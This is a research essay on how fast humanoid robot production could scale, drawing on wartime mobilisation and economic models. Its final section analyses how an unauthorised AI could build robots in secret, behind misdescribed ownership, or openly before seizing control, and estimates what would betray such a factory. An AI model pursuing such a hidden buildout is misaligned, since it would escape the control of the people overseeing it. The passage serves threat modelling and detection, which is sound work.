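Car-parts companies could add to the supply. TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) reports that the German supplier Schaeffler has agreed to provide at least a million joint actuators to Humanoid, a British robot company, through 2031. A million would equip 50,000 robots at 20 actuators each. Spread over five years, that is a useful addition but small compared with the output in the table.

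### Magnets and Chinese export licences

Robot motors need strong, light magnets, usually made with the rare-earth metal neodymium. Makers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium so the magnets keep working when a motor gets hot. China had 61% of rare-earth mining and 91% of refining in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026). Keen and Georges also quote a Japanese official's estimate that Japan makes about 15% of advanced rare-earth magnets and alloys, second only to China. But Japan's magnet makers need imported rare earths, and in early 2026 China tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses.

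Since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. This rule remains in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which cover products with even trace Chinese content, according to Baskaran (*China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, 2025). Beijing paused these a month later. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause, but only to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*).

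Export licensing can cut supply quickly. China exported 1,239 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, 74% less than a year earlier, though exports recovered to 5,952 tonnes in December. Exporters still struggle to tell which products the rules cover. The Business Times' *Beijing's export controls come of age* describes makers of pill boxes and printed billboards asking the commerce ministry whether the small magnets in their products need a licence, and getting vague answers.

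There are enough magnets for the next few years of robot growth if buyers can get them. If each humanoid used 3 kg of magnets, China's exports in December 2025 would have been enough for almost 2 million robots. A billion robots would need 3 million tonnes, about 40 times what China would export in a year at the December rate. Until robot production approaches that scale, the risk falls mainly on robot makers outside China, who depend on Beijing's export licences.

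### Fitting a robot into a workplace

After a robot leaves the factory, it has to be integrated into a workplace. In a warehouse, someone has to choose a task, clear a route, install chargers and put the shelves within the robot's reach. Engineers teach it the task with the real boxes and lighting. They connect it to the software that decides where each box goes, and to the conveyor, which may have to stop when the robot does. A safety assessor considers what happens if it falls or encounters a person. Once the robot is working, people have to deal with its mistakes and repair it.

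BMW Group takes humanoids through four stages: an assessment on paper, laboratory tests with tasks from its own plants, a trial in a plant and finally a pilot. It first tried AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon Robotics, at its Leipzig plant in December 2025. It planned another trial for April 2026 and the pilot for that summer. BMW aimed to have two robots in full production by the end of 2026, according to BMWBlog. Even on schedule, moving two robots from the first plant trial to regular work would take about a year.

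A company trying something for the first time has good reason to go slowly, so these dates don't show how long later sites would take. At its Spartanburg plant in South Carolina, BMW found that robots moved from the laboratory to the production line faster than it had expected. It also had to involve its computing, workplace safety, production and logistics staff early.

### What the robots did in 2025 and 2026

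Most published figures come from companies that make or use the robots.

| Place | Robots | Task | Reported work | Speed against a person | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, South Carolina, 2025 | 2 | Loading metal parts | 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | Not published | Not published |
| ZhaoFeng bearing plant, China | 15 | Loading bearing parts | About 1,000 hours, 60,000 parts | 35–40 seconds, against 15 | Not published |
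| GXO warehouse, Georgia, since 2024 | Not published | Moving totes | More than 100,000 totes | Not published | Not published |
| Siemens plant test, Germany | 1 | Moving containers | Over 8 hours, about 60 an hour | Not published | Not published |
| Figure demonstration, California, 2026 | 3 | Sorting parcels | 200 hours, 249,560 parcels | 2.83 seconds, against 2.79 | None, by the company's account |

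Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets the company set for its robots at Spartanburg. A robot had to complete a cycle within 84 seconds, including 37 for loading, and place all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time. Nobody should have to pause or reset it during a shift. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) notes that Figure did not share how well the robots met these targets.

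The robots loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. At three parts per cycle, each cycle took about 150 seconds on average, well above the 84-second target, although the robots may have spent much of that time waiting for the line. The Czech article *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, from Centrum.cz, adds that car makers almost never publish how long a person takes to do the same job.

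The ZhaoFeng plant, which uses Kuavo humanoids from the Chinese company Leju, is one of the few with a comparison between robots and human workers. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives a success rate above 98% but does not say who measured it. The thousand hours of operation must be the total for all 15 robots, because otherwise each would have loaded only about four parts an hour. Each robot therefore ran for an average of 67 hours in a year.

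AGIBOT, another Chinese robot maker, has proposed a useful measure, which multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task (PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*). Fifteen robots took a year to load ZhaoFeng's 60,000 parts. At 15 seconds a part, a skilled worker could load them in 250 hours, or about six weeks.

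The warehouse company GXO has used Agility's Digit robots in Georgia under a commercial contract since June 2024. They had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025, or about 270 each working day. Agility Robotics (2026) announced in October that GXO would add two more sites in early 2027, but it gave the same total, so the announcement reveals little about the 11 months in between. Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026), a Vietnamese report, notes that the companies have not disclosed the number of robots, the running costs or the payback time. GXO's decision to add sites is better evidence than the tote count, because the company has presumably seen some benefit.

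In the Siemens test, the robot made by the company Humanoid would have moved 270 containers in four and a half hours. It completed more than 90% of its tasks, according to Banker.bg's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026). That could still leave several failures an hour for someone to fix.

Figure's parcel demonstration is the best reason to think robots' slowness is temporary. The Bulgarian site Money.bg reports that one of Figure's newer robots sorted 12,732 parcels in ten hours, while an intern sorted 12,924. In the 200-hour run, three robots took turns so that one could work while another charged. But Figure chose the task and ran the test on its own premises, and sorting parcels at a fixed conveyor is among the most uniform kinds of manual work.

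UBTech has admitted that its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker, and it hopes to reach 80% by 2027 (Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). A company has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so this admission is more believable than most claims. In December 2026, UBTech announced a successor, which it says one person can set up without writing code. According to Gasgoo's *UBTECH Unveils New-Generation Walker S3, Edge Computing Power Reaches 2,070 TOPS* (2026), the new robot has not yet been proven on real production lines.

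### Safety rules for robots that can fall

An emergency stop halts an ordinary robot arm, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, and Agility's new Digit 5 weighs 129 kg. The robot has to keep balancing while it gets into a safe position, so its safety depends on the same motors and software that may have gone wrong.

Existing standards don't adequately cover robots that must balance as they move. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the main standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, while the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that must actively balance. ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable,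 which would mean publication around mid-2028. The standard covers only the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into workplaces.

The draft also excludes underground and nuclear sites, explosive atmospheres and loads such as molten metal. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would need machines in mines, power stations and steelworks, so the standard would not cover some of the most important workplaces.

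Companies can use the robots before a standard exists by assessing each site separately and keeping people away, as Digit's customers have done with physical barriers. But barriers take up floor space and limit the robot to jobs in places nobody else needs to reach. Agility says Digit 4 passed an independent safety assessment on a customer's production line, and that Digit 5 can work without barriers by avoiding people, stopping or sitting down when they come close (Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5*). A government could also save months of approvals by relaxing the rules, but managers would still have to persuade people to work beside machines that might fall on them.

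### Supervision and spare parts

At 98% success, a robot that handles 60 parts an hour needs help about once an hour. If each failure took a person five minutes to fix, one attendant could look after about ten robots, and a million robots would need 100,000 attendants on every shift. Better software could reduce that number quickly, because many failures are dropped parts that the robot could pick up itself.

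Replacing worn joint parts leaves fewer parts for new robots. If half a million humanoids each had to replace two of their six planetary reducers every year, they would use a million reducers, a third of the world's current output. A short working life would also limit the size of the fleet. If robots last three years, a factory making a million a year can keep at most 3 million in service.

Owners can make repairs easier by swapping out a whole arm and having the broken one fixed elsewhere, which UBTech says its new robot allows. They would still need depots, trained technicians and spare arms. Car dealers and garages already have some of this, but they would have to learn a new machine while its design was still changing.

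### Shells, bombers and robots

The army already has the guns, trained crews and ammunition stores it needs to use a 155 mm shell, and it uses each shell once. A robot, by contrast, has to work for years, often in a place that nobody designed for it.

But bombers and tanks, unlike shells, had to last, as robots do, and they needed crews, spare parts and repair depots. A B-24 usually flew with ten men, and a pilot trained for about a year. At their peak in 1944, the Army Air Forces had about 2.4 million people and some 80,000 aircraft, or roughly 30 people for each aircraft. Building spare engines also used production capacity that could have gone into new bombers. Like the repairs at the modification centres, none of this work appears in the wartime output figures.

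Every new bomber also needed another trained crew, and training the crew was the longest part of preparing a wartime aircraft for use. Good enough software would almost remove this step for robots.

As a single customer, the military could run its own flying schools, build airfields to a common pattern and send mechanics wherever it needed them. Robot makers have thousands of customers with different buildings, computer systems and safety managers. An open, state-backed buildout could avoid some of this variation by starting with similar government sites, such as military warehouses, but that would be harder across a whole economy.

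### Would a capable robot need much integration?

The difficulty of installing today's robots may be a poor guide to how hard it would be to install one that could do most manual work. A fixed industrial arm can do so little for itself that engineers have to build a fenced cell around it, make fixtures that hold each part in exactly the right place, and program its movements. Rebuilding an older car plant for this kind of automation often costs more than the machines, according to Centrum.cz. A humanoid could use the existing aisles and shelves in a workplace built for people.

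Some evidence suggests that robots need little preparation before they do useful work. BMW moved its robots out of the laboratory quickly, and BMWBlog relays a claim that 20 demonstrations are enough to teach the AEON robot a task. Agility Robotics says its system fits into factories without costly refitting, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. At ZhaoFeng, however, robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold bearing parts steadily.

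Other robots of the same model should not have to repeat those 15,000 grasps for the same parts, so the grasps are a smaller obstacle than they sound. Much of the integration work is done per task or per site rather than per robot, so a company with many similar buildings could spread the cost over thousands of robots. GXO, for example, has more than 1,000 facilities. Renault plans to go from ten humanoids at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later, which would test how much easier later installations are.

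Whether a technician needs one day or twenty to set up each robot matters more to the early buildout than whether a factory takes six months or ten to refit. At one day each, ten million robots a year would require about 45,000 technicians, which is manageable, and a billion would require about 4.5 million. At 20 days each, even ten million robots a year would require 900,000.

A truly capable robot could probably be installed in close to one day, or could help install the next one. It would need roughly the induction that a new employee gets, plus a charger and access to the site's computers. But the first Western car plants to refit would start well before anyone had a fleet of such robots to do the installing.

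Fitting humanoids into old workplaces may also not be the best use of the money. *Toward deep automation* argues that humanoids suit the jobs left over in factories designed for people, and that simpler machines do better where engineers can design the process and the equipment together. A new gear factory, for example, could use conveyors and fixed arms for most of its work and keep a few humanoids for jams and repairs. This would avoid much of the integration problem, but it would require building the factory first.

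## Could AI direction replace what the war supplied?

A government at war could order car lines to close, but very high profits elsewhere might lead companies to close them too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who wrote the AI Frontiers article, argues that once AI could do people's cognitive work, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Rising prices would bring idle factories back into use, and many people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. Todd gives a reason to expect that much demand. He estimates that a robot would eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, a tenth to a hundredth of what a worker costs in a rich country, though its AI might cost $10 an hour at first.

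Robot production may also scale up faster than wartime production did, because people had to do all the thinking during the war. Packard's draftsmen spent a winter adapting the Merlin engine drawings, and Wright took ten to twelve weeks to train each machine operator. An AI system might finish the drawings in a day and coach a beginner through every cut.

### AI-directed human labour

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide an AI-driven buildout into three stages. (Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, is not the Davidson who proposed the Defense Production Act amendment.) In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it can advise them as they work. In the second, robots replace those workers, and a network of factories can make more factories and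 robots without human labour. In the third, very small machines do the building, which could be much faster because small objects take less time to make.

The first stage needs no new robot hardware, so it could begin earliest. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence they give |
|---|---|---|
| Workers perform like the best workers | 2 | The best produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
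| Companies run like the best companies | 3 | Very productive companies produce 1.7 to 3.7 times the average |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | 2 | None |
| All three together | 12, rounded to about 10 | |

The first factor comes from studies of how much output varies among workers at the same company. In one, a worker one standard deviation above average (better than about five in six colleagues) produced 1.2 times the average. Davidson and Hadshar extend this to a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, who would produce 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9. To double output, AI would therefore have to raise everyone slightly above the level of these workers. Advice can correct a poor method, but it can't steady a welder's hands, and nobody on an assembly line can work faster than the line moves.

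The factor of 3 for better-run companies looks too high. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* cites US government figures showing that a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. It also cites research that attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI might replace. Closing that third of the gap would raise an average plant's productivity by perhaps 12 to 15%. The gain could be larger if AI managed plants better than any existing company does, but a threefold gain would require AI to go well beyond the differences that researchers have measured.

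Davidson and Hadshar simply say that the third factor "could easily be another 2X". That doubling would require about as many people to take up manual work as already do it. The new workers would need machines and materials, and so would existing workers who sped up.

The factors also overlap, because a company with better workers usually looks better run. Taking 1.5 for workers and 1.15 for companies gives a combined gain of about 1.7 times, or 3.5 times if the manual workforce also doubles. That would still be a very large change. By comparison, American aircraft plants raised output per hour of labour by about 40% from January 1942 to their wartime peak, or somewhat more allowing for the aircraft getting bigger.

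AI direction might help a new robot factory more than these economy-wide averages suggest, because its workers would all be beginners with few experts to teach them. In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much of that expertise AI could acquire. Lee thinks that if all the staff of the world's chip factories disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Even if she is right, someone would have to record the experts at work or let the AI spoil some parts while it learns.

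### How long would robots take to double?

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that, in the second stage, the number of robots could at first double in about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on comparing the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output were new buildings and equipment, manufacturers could replace their own stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for AI managing the factories well enough to cut this time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less, but that adjustment depends on the same doubtful gain from better management.

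Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would repay its cost in five months. They lengthen this estimate to one to two years because new factories would have to be built quickly, then shorten it again because AI would replace expensive engineers.

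But a quick payback doesn't mean a factory can quickly make a second robot. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot could repay its cost in six weeks, but that an automated economy would need about a year to double because it also has to make the machines that make everything else.

Davidson and Hadshar are less definite by the end of their appendix. They expect the first doublings to take a few years rather than months or decades. They note that makers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled output about every two years, while the world's stock of industrial robots took six years to double most recently.

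Even doubling every year would be slower than the recent growth of humanoid production, which has doubled every six months. Companies can expand a tiny industry by taking workers, parts and floor space from large ones. The doubling times in this debate apply later, when there is little left to take from other industries and the robots' own output has to supply the next factory.

### Binder's input-output model

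Binder's estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

Binder starts with the American tables for 2017, which divide the economy into about 400 industries, and adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He then replaces every worker with robots and computers. He keeps the techniques of 2017, so a steel mill uses the same furnaces and electricity per tonne. Finally, he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if the economy reinvested everything it made.

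At today's operating hours, that economy would double in 1.2 years. If every plant ran day and night with realistic stops for maintenance, it would double in about 11 months. If robots cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times the computing power, doubling at today's hours would still take only about two years, because making robots takes up 1.4% of output. Machinery takes up 17%, compared with 1% today.

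Today's economy is far from that mix, and Binder models the change separately, using 71 broader industries. He requires output of consumer goods and services to stay at or above today's level. In this model, machinery and metals can double within months, but electricity and other utilities take years because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder uses energy output as his best single measure of the economy's size, and the next table shows how many years it takes to double when plants run around the clock.

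| Share of output invested | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder thinks four to five years is the most plausible result. With half of output invested and a half-year delay, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years, because the economy is making far more machinery by then. In the version without delays, the economy has about 20 million robots around the fourth year, which he considers broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's projections.

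### Would it help to close the car plants?

Binder also tested whether the economy could grow faster by dismantling existing buildings and equipment and reusing their parts. Even with an unrealistically high share recovered, energy output doubled at most a few months sooner. Most equipment is already making things people need, and much of the country's remaining wealth is in houses and shops, which are little use for building factories.

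Postponing purchases of durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators, made almost no difference in the model. This is the model's closest equivalent to the wartime ban on new cars. Binder puts durable goods at less than 2% of consumption, which looks low. In the official accounts, they make up more than a tenth of American consumer spending, although that includes imports and shops' mark-ups. A halt might therefore have a larger effect than he found.

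Still, this is good evidence that a long buildout doesn't require halting civilian output. Doubling an economy's electricity supply requires turbines, transformers and construction crews, and closing a car assembly line provides few of them.

The result is less informative about the first million robots. Binder's 71 industries are too broad to show whether a particular car plant has a motor line that a robot maker could use, or whether the world has enough reducers. A few months can also matter in a small, fast-growing industry. If robot output grew 2.8-fold a year, as American fighter output did, starting three months earlier would mean about 30% more output at any later date.

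### Starting from full automation

Binder's model starts on the day that robots and AI can do every job in the economy. He acknowledges that current humanoids may lack dexterity and intelligence, but says advanced AI could solve these problems "straightforwardly". Any time spent developing durable hands or fitting robots into workplaces comes before his four to five years begin. An anonymous note on an online repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, makes the related criticism that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

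In his AI Frontiers article, Binder defends the assumption by arguing that control has limited robots more than hardware has. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Machines could also use tools mounted directly on their arms instead of gripping handles made for people.

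A commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of Todd's estimate, gives a more recent example. Students built a robot from about $30,000 of parts, and a person steering it remotely could use it to vacuum, make coffee, empty a dishwasher and fold laundry. This is strong evidence that clumsy hardware can do a lot when a capable mind controls it, but it doesn't show that the hardware lasts. Another commenter points out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times as far as the average American drives, and would probably wear out two engines and three transmissions. Todd accepted that maintenance might double his estimate of a robot's hardware costs.

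Binder also argues that if one task in 20 resisted automation, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. The count of workers is right, but Lee observes that such tasks are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine. The tasks may also be skilled ones that a freed office worker could not do without long training.

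Binder dismisses slow adoption as a "rounding error" because nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a few years of slow adoption could account for much of the time that AI systems would still need people after that AI arrives.

### A billion robots within a year of superintelligence?

Kokotajlo expects a far faster scale-up from superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, he guesses that production could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year after superintelligence arrives.

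Kokotajlo's first reason is that a superintelligence would need less practice. It could study two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Ford, then take a week to plan how to refit factories to make a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. He also argues that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, though both face the same physical obstacles, and he thinks a superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of Elon Musk as Musk is of typical competitors. It could also copy itself, whereas Musk is one person with a limited staff. Finally, Kokotajlo thinks nanotechnology might make growth faster still.

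From his starting figure of 10,000 robots a year, the six-month plan would multiply output by 100, to a million, and reaching a billion in the following six months would multiply it by 1,000. Even the first step would be hard with today's suppliers. Making a million fairly simple humanoids a year would take twice as many planetary reducers as the world now makes, and making a billion would take 2,000 times current production. Superintelligence might design a robot without these reducers, but someone would still have to build factories for whatever replaced them.

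The one-year figure also matches Kokotajlo's guess of five years for a human-run buildout, sped up fivefold. Todd replied that another fivefold speed-up sounded plausible. But the five-year guess assumed tenfold growth every year. At the growth rate of wartime fighter production, reaching a billion robots would take about 11 years, or a little over two with a fivefold speed-up.

Musk's robot programme at Tesla is a useful check on the SpaceX comparison. Tesla's quick refit at Fremont supports Kokotajlo's view that a determined company can move fast, but Tesla still has not finished the robot's hand. A superintelligence might solve the hand sooner, but the comparison between rocket companies can't show how much sooner, because both companies had human engineers and SpaceX learned a great deal from rockets that exploded.

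### The five conditions under AI direction

AI could replace some of the wartime conditions more easily than others.

| Wartime condition | What AI could supply | What it could not supply alone | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare labour | Engineers, coaching for beginners, later robot workers | Hands-on experience at the start | Whether AI can learn unwritten skills quickly |
| Halted civilian output | Plans for refitting factories | The legal power to close rivals' lines | How much a halt would speed up the first robots |
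| Contracts that moved risk to the state | Better forecasts and cheaper designs | Money for factories before the robots work | Whether expected profits would be enough |
| Central command | Rapid planning across thousands of suppliers | Legal authority and honest reports | Whether high prices could do the same job |
| Mature designs | Faster design and simulation | Tested hardware and parts already made | How much testing AI could avoid |

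AI could gain legal authority only through people who already have it. In Kokotajlo's fast scenario, the government waives its usual rules, perhaps because the AI has convinced it to. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in such a buildout. Such governments could probably reassign factories with less resistance, but they would still depend on suppliers in countries they don't control.

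Planning is AI's clearest advantage over the War Production Board. A commenter on the Davidson and MacAskill podcast distinguishes between using prices to calculate where resources should go and using them to learn what people want and would accept. The commenter expects superintelligence to be good at the calculation but perhaps much worse at learning people's private preferences. A gear maker, for example, may not say what payment it would accept to break a contract.

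AI could improve robot designs faster than it could increase the supply of parts. It could help send existing gears where they are most useful, or design robots that need fewer of them. But manufacturers would have to build the first robots from parts that factories had already made, or wait for new tools to make more.

### Why testing and construction take time

Robot makers could speed up some tests by using more robots. Suppose a company wants 90% confidence that a robot runs for at least 10,000 hours between failures on average. If failures occur at random, it needs about 23,000 hours of running in total without a failure. One robot would take more than two and a half years, but 1,000 robots could do it in a day.

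However, running a thousand robots for a day would not reveal a gear that wears out after 5,000 hours. Someone has to run at least a few gears for that long, which takes seven months nonstop, or find a reliable way to speed up the wear. If a robot will bend its elbow for two hours a day, a test rig that bends it continuously can imitate a year's use in a month. Most of the fast estimates assume robots that work day and night, and for these the method saves less time because there is little idle time to remove. Engineers can also test at higher loads and temperatures, but these may cause failures that would never happen in ordinary use.

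AI could simulate millions of designs and reject most of them before anyone built one. It could also test many of the rest in parallel and use early signs of damage to predict which would last. Simulations are better at predicting how an arm moves than how grease breaks down or a glove tears, so some physical tests would still be needed. A company might start production before those tests finished and risk the kind of repairs that the B-29 needed.

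Building factories and tools takes a minimum amount of time, even under AI direction. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and cuts the physical work to the fastest times shown to be possible. Even then, concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a chip factory needs production runs to reveal why some chips fail. He allows three months to make a large power transformer and about 90 days for advanced chips to pass through a factory today. He assumes AI could make such production cycles about three times as fast, but nobody has yet shown this across industry.

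### Robots building robots

As Todd notes when discussing his estimate, human labour is unlikely to limit production of the first few million robots a year, so replacing workers with robots would not help much at first. The main early gain might come from running plants overnight, although people can do that too, as they did during the war.

Robot workers would matter more as output approached Todd's figure of a billion robots a year, when assembly alone could require millions of people. They could matter earlier where workers are scarce, such as at a remote mine or in a town with several new factories.

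Cheap robot labour might also change how companies make things. Binder finds that American industry used more workers and less equipment per unit of output in 1947 than in 2017. If labour were free, an economy could copy itself more than twice as fast with 1947 production methods as with 2017 ones. A company with plenty of robots but few advanced machines could therefore return to older methods for some goods. Binder estimates that an automated economy combining such methods with other savings could double in four to eight months.

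One commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs* argues that dexterous robot hands could build more of themselves without new heavy machinery, because individual people can build good mechanical hands. That might work for assembly, but the hands would still need motors, bearings and chips. Robots would have to make those parts too before they could keep building hands without outside supplies.

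Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate from past cost reductions in other industries that robot numbers would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Going from 16,000 humanoids to a billion takes about 16 doublings. If the first took a year and the growth rate doubled after every third one, all 16 would take about six years, instead of 16 years at a constant growth rate.

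Construction delays would weaken this effect. In a simplified version of Binder's model, the growth rate g satisfies g = r × e^(−gL), where r is the growth rate without delays and L is the delay in years. Suppose the machines could double their own number every 4.2 months if new ones started work immediately. With a half-year delay, doubling would take 7.3 months. Making the machines twice as productive would then cut the doubling time to 4.9 months, a reduction of about a third, compared with a half if there were no delay. The faster the machines could copy themselves, the larger the share of each doubling time they would spend waiting for new factories to open.

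## What would a hidden or unauthorised buildout lack?

An AI system acting without permission would face the same delays as any other robot maker. It would need gears, a building, human workers at the start and months of testing, and it might have to get them without the help that governments gave in the war. How much help it would lose depends on what people know about the robots. There are three cases:

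- Secret production. Outsiders don't know that the factory exists, or don't know that it makes robots.
- Misdescribed production. The factory is in plain view, but people are wrong about who directs it or what the robots are for.
- Open production with a later change of control. Companies and governments order the robots and believe they control them, until the robots stop obeying.

In the open case, the production is lawful and only the later seizure of the robots lacks consent. A buildout can also be secret and still have a government's full authority, as the atomic bomb project did.

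### The five conditions in each case

| Wartime condition | Secret production | Misdescribed production | Open production, later change of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare labour | A small workforce at most | Ordinary hiring | Ordinary hiring, perhaps with public training |
| Halted civilian output | No | No | If a government orders it |
| State takes on the risk | No | Ordinary loans and subsidies at most | If a government wants the robots enough |
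| Central command | Over its own sites only | Over its own sites only | If a government provides it |
| Mature designs | Copies of existing robots, with little experience of using them | Most of what other makers have | Everything the industry learns |

A secret factory could copy a robot that is already on sale, but it would struggle to improve it. Figure found its robot's weakest part, the forearm, by running the robot for months in a BMW plant. A secret maker could learn only in its own buildings. It also couldn't sell its robots, so it would earn none of the high margins that Todd expects will fund expansion.

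A hidden or unauthorised buildout would also lose most of its trade with the rest of the economy. AI 2027 estimates that a robot economy that had to supply itself with everything would double in about a year, and that the special economic zones in its scenario would grow faster because they could trade with the human economy.

A factory whose purpose was misdescribed could hire, borrow and sell like any other company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes something like this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). In his scenario, AI systems recruit human allies, who acquire property where the systems can run servers and build robots. Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond, because this "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people.

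An ordinary robot company is in a fairly good position, since humanoid output has recently doubled every six months without a war. But to get more of the wartime advantages, it would have to ask a government, and public money brings auditors, as it did at the Army's Mesquite shell plant.

Only open production could have all five conditions, and even then only if a government treated robots as urgent enough to supply them.

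### A hidden factory for 100,000 robots a year

A secret project making 100,000 humanoids a year, about six times world output in 2025, would need about 1.1 million square feet of factory at the density Denain and Rivière estimate, 0.09 robots a year per square foot. That is roughly 14 football pitches, or a fifth of one of Tesla's largest plants. The project would employ 400 to 1,200 people if staffing scaled in proportion from their estimate for 10 million robots, or nearly 8,000 at the staffing planned for Agility's RoboFab.

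The gears would be harder to overlook:

| Reducer type | Needed for 100,000 humanoids | World output a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 600,000 | 3 million | 20% |
| Cycloidal | 400,000 | 2 million | 20% |
| Strain wave (compact gears for wrists and fingers) | 1.2 million | 12 million | 10% |

Gear makers would certainly notice a customer of this size, and their other customers would too, because a buyer that took a fifth of the supply would make everyone else's deliveries late or more expensive. A better-run factory might fit the same output into much less space, but it would still need as many gears. If the project made its own gears, it would have to hide a second factory and would need precision grinding machines and experienced people to run them.

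Customs officials would see part of the supply if the factory were outside China. At 3 kg of magnets per robot, the project would need 300 tonnes a year. That is well under 1% of China's magnet exports at their December 2025 rate, so the purchases would barely affect the market. But China requires export licences for some magnets, so even small sales of those would be recorded.

Utilities and neighbours would learn less. They could tell that the factory existed without knowing what it made or who was behind it. An electricity company would know the plant as a large customer, but assembling robots probably takes much less power than running a big data centre. Neighbours would see a big building, staff arriving and lorries leaving. The factory would produce about 22 tonnes of robots a day, roughly one lorry-load by weight, which is unremarkable for a factory.

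A hidden buildout would also need somewhere to put its robots. If each drew 500 watts on average, 100,000 of them would use 50 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about 130 megawatts, and suggests monitoring electricity grids for secret data centres. Robots spread over many sites would be harder to find by monitoring the grid, but more people would come across them.

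Investigators might count robot gears to look for a hidden buildout, much as they can count chips to look for hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder can probably be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure puts a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden data centre. The paper describes a site with 100,000 H100s or their equivalent as difficult to conceal, but does not rule one out.

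The same calculation for planetary reducers is less reassuring. If investigators could not trace 22% of a year's output, the share of chips still untraced after the first count, the missing gears could supply about 110,000 humanoids. If they narrowed the gap to 5%, the limit would fall to 25,000. Gears might also be harder to trace than chips, since many kinds of factories use them and few makers publish their output. Suppliers would therefore probably notice a secret project building 100,000 robots a year, but nobody could be sure of finding it unless someone was collecting the suppliers' records.

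These shares will also shrink as the industry grows. If reducer output quadruples by 2030, as Denain and Rivière expect, 100,000 humanoids would need 5% of the planetary and cycloidal reducers made that year. Those humanoids would equal about a twelfth of the 1.2 million that Bank of America expects in 2030, compared with six times the world's current output.

### A thousand robots

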